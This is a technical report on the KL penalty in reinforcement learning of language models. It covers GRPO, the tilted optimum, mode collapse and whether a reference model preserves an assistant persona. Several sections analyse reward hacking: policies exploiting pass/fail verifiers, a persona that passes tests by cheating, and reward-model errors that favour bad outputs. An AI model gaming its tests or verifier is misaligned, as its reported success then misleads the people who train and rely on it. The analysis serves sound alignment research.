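# Dropping the KL Penalty in Reasoning-Model Reinforcement Learning, and Other Ways to Hold a Model to a Reference Persona

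## Background: the reference model, the KL penalty and personas

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly produces responses to prompts, a scoring rule rates them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring responses more likely. For years developers also included a penalty that grows as the model in training moves away from a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference model. It is usually called the KL penalty because it measures that distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that makers of reasoning models have often left the penalty out. Whether this matters for the character a model presents to its users depends on what the penalty was doing.

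### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It works one token at a time, so the probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Given a prompt x, the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over responses y, called a policy in reinforcement learning. Two responses sampled from the same policy on the same prompt can differ a good deal, and any kind of training changes their probabilities.

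In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which will continue a news article, a forum argument or a Python file. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model on prompts paired with good responses, so that it answers a question, whereas a base model might continue with more questions. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm discussed below, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 776,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions for this stage.

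Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits tasks where people can recognise a good response but can't write down a rule for one. People compare responses, developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices, and the policy learns to score well on that model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labelers to pick the best of four story continuations. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to teach a version of GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations, which labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

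A reward model estimates what people like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces it with a program that checks the final answer or runs a set of tests, and the rest of the training loop stays the same. The reward is often binary, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Such a reward doesn't depend on the style of the response, so a warm explanation, a curt one and a page of rambling all earn 1 if they end in the right number.

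### KL divergence

For a policy π and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the KL divergence on a given prompt is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6 and only three responses are possible. These numbers are invented for the purpose:

| Response | Reference | Policy | ln(policy/reference) | Policy × log ratio |
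|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly worked answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.693 | −0.208 |
| Dry worked answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare number | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.386 | 0.555 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | | 0.347 |

The policy is 0.347 nats from the reference. Measured from reference to policy, the figure is 0.277, so this is not a distance in the strict sense. The direction affects what the penalty discourages. A policy that always gave the friendly answer would be only 0.51 nats from the reference, even though it had abandoned the other two responses, while one that always gave the bare number would be 2.30 nats away. The penalty is therefore small for dropping some of the reference model's habits and large for taking up something the reference model rarely does. If the reference gave a response zero probability, any use of it would make the penalty infinite.

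The sum depends only on probabilities. If the bare number were replaced by an insult with the same two probabilities, the divergence would still be 0.347.

Nobody can compute this sum for a real model. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write 24 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,257, which already allows about 10¹¹³ continuations. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes the exact computation as intractable for two arbitrary language models. Practitioners instead draw responses from the policy, look up their probabilities under both models, and average the log ratios. The responses should come from the policy because the definition weights each log ratio by the policy's probability; Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, writes the divergence as an average over draws from the first of the two distributions. This requires little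 extra sampling, since the training loop already generates those responses in order to score them.

The simple average is noisy. In the example, a single draw yields −0.693, 0 or 1.386, so an unlucky batch can give a negative estimate of the KL divergence, which is never negative. *DeepSeekMath* uses a different estimator, u − ln u − 1, where u is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. On the three responses it gives 0.307, 0 and 0.636. None of these is negative, and their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is still 0.347. According to the documentation for one implementation, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy itself. On tokens from any other source, it stays nonnegative but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

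### The GRPO objective

Most of the reasoning recipes at issue use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. For each question q the algorithm samples a group of G responses, $o_1$ to $o_G$. Token t of response i then receives a score,

$$S_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)$$

and the algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the average score minus the penalty:

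$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\operatorname{mean}_{q,i,t}\big(S_{i,t}-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

Three policies appear in it, explicitly or inside ρ: the current policy $\pi_\theta$, the recent snapshot $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that generated the responses, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The mean is over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group, then over the questions.

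The group-relative advantage $\hat A_i$ is the reward of response i minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in four is correct, the correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline instead, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, points out that only the policy and the reference then have to stay in memory. When all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so only the KL term, which pulls the policy back toward the reference, affects the update for that question.

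The probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the snapshot. The ratio is used because the responses come from the snapshot. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that weighting by this ratio approximates an update on samples from the current policy.

Clipping acts on this ratio. With ε = 0.2, if a response had a positive advantage, raising the probability of one of its tokens improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. If the advantage was negative, lowering a token's probability improves the objective only until the ratio falls to 0.8. Clipping removes the incentive for larger moves but doesn't prevent them, because an update driven by other tokens can still cause them.

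The last term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. PPO as used in RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the objective, which keeps the advantage calculation simple. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. That run used a trained reward model. Later recipes kept the objective but replaced the reward model with a verifier.

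The objective, including its KL term, is an average over the training questions. If those questions are all mathematics, the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on mathematics questions. It does not directly measure how the model answers someone who is upset, or who asks for help with something dangerous.

### What clipping limits and what the penalty limits

Clipping and the KL term both hold the policy back, but they compare it with different models, so one can't substitute for the other. Clipping compares the policy with the snapshot, which the algorithm replaces with the current policy before each new batch of responses. The KL term compares the policy with the reference, which stays fixed.

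Clipping limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, while the KL penalty discourages total drift from the reference model. Suppose the reference model chooses a token 1% of the time, reward favours that token, and its probability rises by the full 20% that clipping allows in each round of sampling and updating. After 22 rounds, its probability is about 55%. If the other tokens keep their relative shares, the KL divergence at that position is then about 1.86 nats, and with β at 0.04 the penalty lowers the objective there by about 0.07. The penalty would be the same if the policy had taken 2,000 rounds to get there.

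The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference but sets no fixed limit, so the policy will keep moving as long as the added reward outweighs the added penalty. The reference is not always the model from the start of training. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* copies the current policy into the reference at the start of each outer iteration, so the penalty measures only the total displacement since the latest copy.

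Clipping probably had almost no effect in the main *DeepSeekMath* run. The policy received only one update after each round of sampling, so at that point it was still identical to the snapshot, every ratio was 1, and there was nothing to clip. The KL term was the only part of the objective that restrained the policy, though a small learning rate also limited how far it moved.

### Where the penalty came from

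The idea is older than chatbots built on large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained recurrent neural networks, an earlier kind of sequence model, to compose melodies and to propose drug-like molecules. They first trained a network on existing examples and froze a copy. Then they trained a second network by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]/c - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

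where p is the frozen network, q the one in training, r the reward and c a constant. Multiply through by c and this is the modern objective, with c in the role of β. The approach came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying near some prior behaviour. Jaques and colleagues gave two reasons for it that still sound current. Rewards written by hand, such as rules of music theory, are incomplete and nobody should trust them fully. And earlier methods, which used the trained network only as a starting point, let reinforcement learning overwrite what it had learned from data.

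Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to pretrained language models fine-tuned on human preferences. They explained that it acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps outputs varied, and that it keeps the policy near text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and relevant. When they trained without it on a sentiment reward, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

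They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare. Their remedy was to choose a target KL and let a controller adjust β during training:

$$\delta_t = \frac{D_t}{D^{*}}-1, \qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,\big(1+K\operatorname{clip}(\delta_t,-0.2,0.2)\big)$$

Here $D_t$ is the current KL divergence from the reference, $D^{*}$ is the target, $\delta_t$ is the relative error, and K is 0.1. If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 5.7 nats the error is −0.05 and β falls by 0.5%. Since no step changes β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 steps.

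The KL targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, which are large for 24 tokens of text. At 10 nats, the policy's continuations are, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The policy could evidently stay "close to the reference" in this sense and still change its tone thoroughly, as the training intended.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) found that PPO with an adaptive controller began to lose reward partway through training, because the policy had already moved so far that the penalty outweighed everything else. PPO with no KL control reached a higher reward, but with much higher divergence. Practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, according to Lambert, and many reasoning recipes now use no KL term.

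One accident from the 2019 work bears on character more than any of the planned experiments do. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which would ordinarily have produced nonsense. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still regularised the model toward natural language while it optimised for the worst-rated text. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to write only those, whatever the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues remark that the output was maximally bad rather than gibberish. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop it from becoming sexually explicit.

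### Personas

Fluency and character can vary separately, so character needs its own description. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one as a hypothesis in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting text written by and about people requires it. In their account, later training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and users of a chat model mostly interact with that character. More formally, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, and each later training example acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is, shifting weight towards personas that would have given the trained response. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes broadly malicious, because someone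 who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious in general. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. They see no sign that it became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to acquire goals that belong to no persona.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, a correct proof is weak evidence about the Assistant's character, since a kind tutor and a cold one could both have written it. A solution that passes the tests by cheating is stronger evidence. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may run for thousands of updates on rewards that don't measure manner or values, so something else may have to hold the persona in place. The KL penalty is the obvious candidate. Learning from the model's own samples might also keep the changes small,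 or other data in the training mix might preserve the persona. Perhaps nothing needs to hold it in place, because rewarding right answers has little effect on it.

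## Theory: the penalty reweights the reference distribution by reward

For a given reference model, reward and β, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. The highest-scoring policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Real training runs don't reach this policy, but the formula shows what the penalty pulls them towards, and so what a developer gives up by removing it.

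### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. If response y earns reward r(y), the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't sum to 1 across responses. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it:

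$$Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^{*}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Now π* is a proper distribution, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique best policy is therefore π*, with a score of β ln Z. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(reward/β) and renormalising is called tilting, and π* is the tilted distribution.

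The last equation also applies to policies that fall short of the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that maximising the objective over any set of policies is equivalent to finding the policy in that set with the smallest KL divergence to the tilted distribution. A developer who trains with the penalty is therefore fitting the model to a particular target, even if nobody has written it down. If the developer later resets the reference to the current policy, further training applies another tilt on top of the first.

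Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The proof requires Z to be finite. This holds for any reward with an upper limit, such as a pass/fail check, but not for some rewards without one.

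### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. In logarithms,

$$\ln\pi^{*}(y)=\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\ln Z$$

so each response starts from its log-probability under the reference and receives a correction from its reward. β sets the strength of the evidence. At β = 0.5, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by 7.4, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000. Training then becomes variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that is hard to sample from with a distribution that is easy to sample from.

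Calling the reward "evidence" is slightly loose, because a reward is not an observation of anything and probability theory does not determine what β should be. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on such settings. The account also doesn't explain why average reward in RLHF runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A run can go wrong because the target was bad or because the optimiser failed to reach a good one, and these problems need different fixes. Korbak and colleagues add that one can sample from such a target without training. Their simplest example is filtering, which discards unacceptable outputs from the original model and generates again. With a 0-or-1 reward, a small change to this procedure gives the tilted distribution for any β. The modified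 filter keeps every correct response, keeps a wrong one with probability exp(−1/β), and otherwise draws again.

Korbak and colleagues argue for the penalty by describing what happens without it. If the objective is expected reward alone and one response scores highest, the optimal policy produces that response every time. They call this distribution collapse, and cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it, because even if one response really were the best, people would not want a language model to say only that. They also claim that RLHF succeeds because it fits a target distribution rather than because it maximises reward, since other methods fit such a target without reinforcement learning and reach comparable results.

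This argument fits learned reward models, which give nearly every response a slightly different score, but verifiable rewards often give many responses exactly the same score. Korbak and colleagues note that when several responses tie for the highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on them, which doesn't determine how it divides that probability among them.

### Right and wrong answers

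Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model answers a certain problem correctly 20% of the time: 15% by algebra and 5% by drawing a diagram. Tilting multiplies both correct probabilities by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong one alone before renormalising. If p is the reference model's success rate, the odds of success become

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{correct})}{\pi^{*}(\text{wrong})}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

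With p = 0.2, the odds of success start at 1 to 4. They rise to 1.85 to 1 (a success rate of about 65%) at β = 0.5, and to about 5,500 to 1 at β = 0.1.

| | Reference | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by algebra | 0.15 | 0.487 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| Correct, by diagram | 0.05 | 0.162 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.351 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.47 | 1.607 | 1.609 |

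Algebra stays three times as likely as the diagram in every column. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) highlights this property: at the optimum, equally correct responses keep the probability ratio they had under the reference. The ratio changes when their rewards differ. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) considers a model whose reward is its own log-probability. The optimum then raises every reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalizes. At β = 1, responses with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would move to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. So the penalty preserves proportions only among responses with equal rewards, and does not preserve diversity in general.

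The same value of β also has very different effects on easy and hard problems. At β = 0.5, the optimum raises a success rate of 50% to 88%, but raises 1% only to about 7%. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of how often the reference model succeeds. By Dymetman's calculation, reaching 90% success requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

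As β approaches 0, wrong answers disappear and the optimum becomes the reference model conditioned on success. This is the distribution that plain filtering produces, and its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/p), or ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats here. A policy that is always correct can't get any closer. For such a policy, Dymetman's proof splits the divergence into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac{1}{p}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid\text{correct}))$$

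The first part is the divergence needed to be right, and the second is divergence that earned no reward. A policy that always uses algebra is 1.90 nats from the reference, of which 0.29 were unnecessary, and one that always draws a diagram is 3.00 nats away, of which 1.39 were unnecessary.

A small β affects these two parts very differently. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, going from 20% to 100% success gains 0.8 in reward and adds at least 0.064 in penalty. At the exact optimum, only about one answer in 18 billion would be wrong, so a penalty this size can hardly prevent the model from learning to answer correctly. (GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for 0-or-1 rewards, so 0.04 in that paper is at least as weak as 0.02 in this calculation.) But switching from algebra to diagrams gains no reward that could offset even a weak penalty. The same is true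 of a change of tone between two equally correct answers to a training problem.

### A small penalty and no penalty

When β is exactly 0, the objective is only the success rate. The table below compares three policies that always answer the example problem correctly.

| Policy | Score at β = 0.04 | Score at β = 0.001 | Score at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference conditioned on success | 0.936 | 0.9984 | 1 |
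| Always algebra | 0.924 | 0.9981 | 1 |
| Always diagram | 0.880 | 0.9970 | 1 |

The gaps shrink as β falls, but the order stays the same for every positive β. The optimum therefore approaches a single distribution as β tends to 0. At β = 0 the order disappears, and every distribution over correct answers is optimal, regardless of the reference model.

Which of these solutions a run reaches then depends on where the optimiser starts and how it moves. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse GRPO with β = 0 and conclude that it tends to favour whichever correct solution was already more common. All correct responses in a group receive the same advantage, but a common solution turns up in more of the samples and so receives more of the upward updates. Under their assumptions, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct solutions at each step is

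$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\ln\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]=\eta\,A^{+}K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct response and K the number of samples. In the example, algebra starts 10 percentage points ahead. That lead widens the ratio, which widens the lead. Eventually the sampler stops finding the rarer solution at all. In groups of eight, a response with 5% probability appears in about 34% of groups, and one with 0.1% probability in fewer than 1%.

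Lochab and colleagues checked this in a toy problem with three correct outputs and so few learnable probabilities that they could follow the whole distribution. The probability ended up on the output that started with the highest probability. When all outputs started equal, chance differences between batches determined which one ended up with it. In a similar toy problem by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, with 100 possible actions and two rewarded regions, GRPO kept both regions at every positive β. *Tilting* explains that result well, because any positive β makes a lopsided solution worse than a proportionate one.

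*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected-reward objective itself creates the pressure to collapse, so a KL term only counteracts that pressure and needs careful tuning. At the exact optimum, every positive β preserves the proportions, so no tuning would be needed to keep them. In a real run, however, the opposing pressures act while the policy is still far from the optimum, and a very weak penalty may act too slowly to matter.

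Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that a policy trained without an explicit penalty typically still stays close to the reference model in KL divergence, because training starts there and usually stops well before convergence. Lochab and colleagues' toy example is also simpler than a language model, where updating one solution changes the probability of many others. Setting β = 0 removes a preference from the objective, but how far a model then drifts has to be measured.

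### What the derivation assumes

The tilted distribution is the optimum if the policy can represent any distribution, the optimiser finds the best policy, and each prompt can be optimised independently. None of these assumptions quite holds for a language model.

The first assumption matters, as Dymetman shows with three-token sequences over a vocabulary of three. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last tokens match, and the reference model gets this right about 35% of the time. The policy in training chooses its third token based only on the second, so it can't directly copy the first. It can still succeed by repeating one token throughout, and it does this more as β falls. At β = 0.2 it places 97% of its probability on the three sequences made of a single repeated token, and at β = 0.1 it places 97% on one of them. The reference model conditioned on success would instead give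 about 49% of its probability to the other six correct sequences.

The cause is the exchange rate between success and closeness. For any two policies,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\big[\text{success}(\pi')-\text{success}(\pi)\big]-\beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Another of Dymetman's examples compares a policy that succeeds 93% of the time and nearly matches the reference's proportions with a lopsided one that succeeds 98% of the time. The lopsided policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064. Neither would be optimal if the policy could represent any distribution, but when it can't represent the ideal one, a small β favours extra success despite almost any loss of diversity. It is unclear how closely a large transformer resembles the restricted policies in this example. Dymetman calls the argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

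Imperfect optimisation causes a similar problem. When Dymetman gave the toy policy enough freedom to represent the ideal distribution, gradient ascent at small β still collapsed, because early updates towards correctness moved the policy into a narrow solution before the penalty could counteract them. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Language-model training is harder still because it must estimate both reward and KL from samples. In practice, a very small β may therefore have much the same effect as no penalty.

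One response is to train the model directly toward the reference distribution conditioned on success. For this target, the usual KL direction is infinite for any model that ever gives a wrong answer, so *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of other divergences. On a formal theorem-proving benchmark, its method achieved higher coverage than earlier methods while staying on the best available trade-off between coverage and precision.

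Raising β is the simpler option, but it can limit how often the model succeeds. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. On a task called PantryPlan, β = 0.3 kept a diversity score for correct answers at 0.931, close to the initial model's 0.91, and at least one of eight samples was correct 82.5% of the time. On another task, MathIR, the same β gave a success rate of only 20.7% by that measure, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training. One possible reason, based on the odds formula, is that β = 0.3 lets the odds of success rise at most about 28-fold, so a problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts would still be solved less than 3% of the time.

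The theory treats prompts separately, but a network shares its parameters across all of them, so an update on one problem alters the answers to others. On prompts outside the training set, neither reward nor penalty applies, so every behaviour scores equally under the objective, just as every correct policy does at β = 0. Whether the model's behaviour changes on these prompts depends on how the network generalises.

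### Faulty rewards

So far we have assumed that the reward correctly measures how good a response is. In RLHF it often doesn't, and the penalty was partly meant to protect against this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail completely. It models the reward as true utility plus an error, and the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. The paper proves that, for a heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

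Suppose, for example, that under the reference model the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1, which gives an average of 2. If an altered model scores above 1,000 on 1% of its responses, the average reward rises to about 22, while the KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats. If it instead scores above a million on one in 100,000 responses, the average is still about 22 and the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. No fixed β can prevent this, because the reward gained per nat is unbounded. In the derivation, Z is infinite, so there is no tilted optimum.

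If those enormous scores come from error, the policy is no more useful than the reference despite its high reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also prove that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the true utility of the optimal policy arbitrarily high. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

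Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. Scores from one 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normal. A search for adversarial strings found nothing worth exploiting, because using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem also shows only that bad low-KL policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to find one. They note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, so the result doesn't apply to a verifier whose reward is always 0 or 1.

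Bounded errors can still do a lot of damage. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that is accurate on typical outputs but overrates a few rare bad ones. If the reference model produced bad outputs once in 1,000 times and the judge scored them half a point above good ones, the judge would look excellent on ordinary samples. Tilting multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(0.5/β), so bad outputs become the majority once β drops below about 0.072, and at β = 0.04 they make up 99.6% of the optimal policy's outputs.

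A pass/fail verifier gives any exploit it accepts the same reward as a correct answer, so the tilted policy keeps the two in their original proportions. If the reference model solves a problem legitimately 20% of the time and exploits the verifier 0.1% of the time, exploits remain about 0.5% of accepted answers at any positive β. The risk is greater on hard problems. If legitimate solutions occur once in a million attempts and exploits once in 1,000, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 exploits the verifier about 96% of the time.

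*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that limiting KL divergence keeps exploits rare only if they were rare under the reference and the limit is tight, because the penalty doesn't depend on which accepted answers are correct. In the hard-problem example, a cap of 1 nat would hold cheating to about 22% of responses. But making the honest solution reliable takes 13.8 nats, so the same cap would prevent that too.

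## Theory: does staying close to a base model preserve a particular persona?

The KL penalty favours keeping equally rewarded responses in the same relative proportions as in the reference model. That would preserve a persona if nearly all of the reference model's responses were in that persona. If the responses were in several personas, the penalty would favour keeping the same mix, and the reward can still make one persona more common at the expense of another.

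### The reference as a mixture of personas

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt by drawing a persona and then writing as that persona. If persona i has weight $w_i$ and writes response y with probability $\pi_i(y|x)$, then

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y|x)$$

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a language model's distribution can be written as a mixture like this, for example with one component for each source of its training text. The weights depend on the prompt, since a question in a forum thread gives more weight to different writers than the same question put to an assistant. They also depend on how the distribution is divided into characters, which can be done in many ways.

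Tilting, which Korbak and colleagues read as a Bayesian update, multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β). With a 0-or-1 reward, a persona that is right with probability $\mu_i$ has that share of its responses multiplied by exp(1/β), while the rest stay as they were. Adding up each persona's responses and renormalising gives its new weight:

$$w_i^{*}=\frac{w_i\left[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu_i\right]}{\sum_j w_j\left[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu_j\right]}$$

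Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *PerMix-RLVR* for what they call styles, which cover tone, vocabulary, formatting and how closely a response keeps to an assigned persona. They treat it as a filter that favours styles in which the reference model reasons well. Their version assumes that style and reasoning separate cleanly, though they acknowledge that the two are entangled in real outputs. The algebra works for any mixture, but calling the mixture's components personas is an interpretation.

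In the following invented example, three characters answer mathematics questions.

| Persona | Success rate | Old weight | New weight, β = 0.5 | New weight, β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tutor | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Textbook author | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Contest coach | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The coach is right three times as often as the tutor, yet its weight only about doubles. As β approaches 0, each persona's weight is multiplied by its success rate divided by the overall success rate. The overall rate here is 0.405, so no weight can grow by more than a factor of 2.5. Weights can shift much more on hard problems. If a persona with a weight of 0.0005 always passes by exploiting the tests, and the other personas succeed 0.05% of the time, it ends up with half the total weight.

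Tilting also changes how each persona writes. At β = 0.5 the tutor's success rate rises from 30% to 76%, which removes much of the reason to replace the tutor. The chain rule for KL divergence separates the two kinds of change. If v is the new set of weights and $q_i$ the new behaviour of persona i,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v\,\|\,w)+\sum_i v_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

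The two sides are equal if every response reveals which persona wrote it, and also at the tilted optimum. In the example at β = 0.5, the total is 0.391 nats. Only 0.042 nats come from the change of weights, and most of the total comes from the same personas being right more often.

This reassuring result assumes that training can improve every persona. The following calculation is this report's own, not from *PerMix-RLVR*. Suppose training can change only the weights, so that each persona keeps its old success rate, and suppose responses reveal their persona. The best weights are then proportional to $w_i\exp(\mu_i/\beta)$. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the coach's weight rises from 5% to 99.7%, whereas the same penalty permits only a doubling when training can improve every persona.

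### The price of changing persona

How much can the penalty charge for a complete change of character? The answer follows from the mixture in one line, in another original derivation. If the policy becomes persona k, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_k(y)\ln\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\sum_i w_i\pi_i(y)}\le\sum_y \pi_k(y)\ln\frac{\pi_k(y)}{w_k\pi_k(y)}=\ln\frac{1}{w_k}$$

because the full mixture gives each response at least the probability that persona k contributes to it. The length of the response does not appear anywhere. A persona with 1% of the weight costs at most 4.6 nats, whether it writes one sentence or fifty pages.

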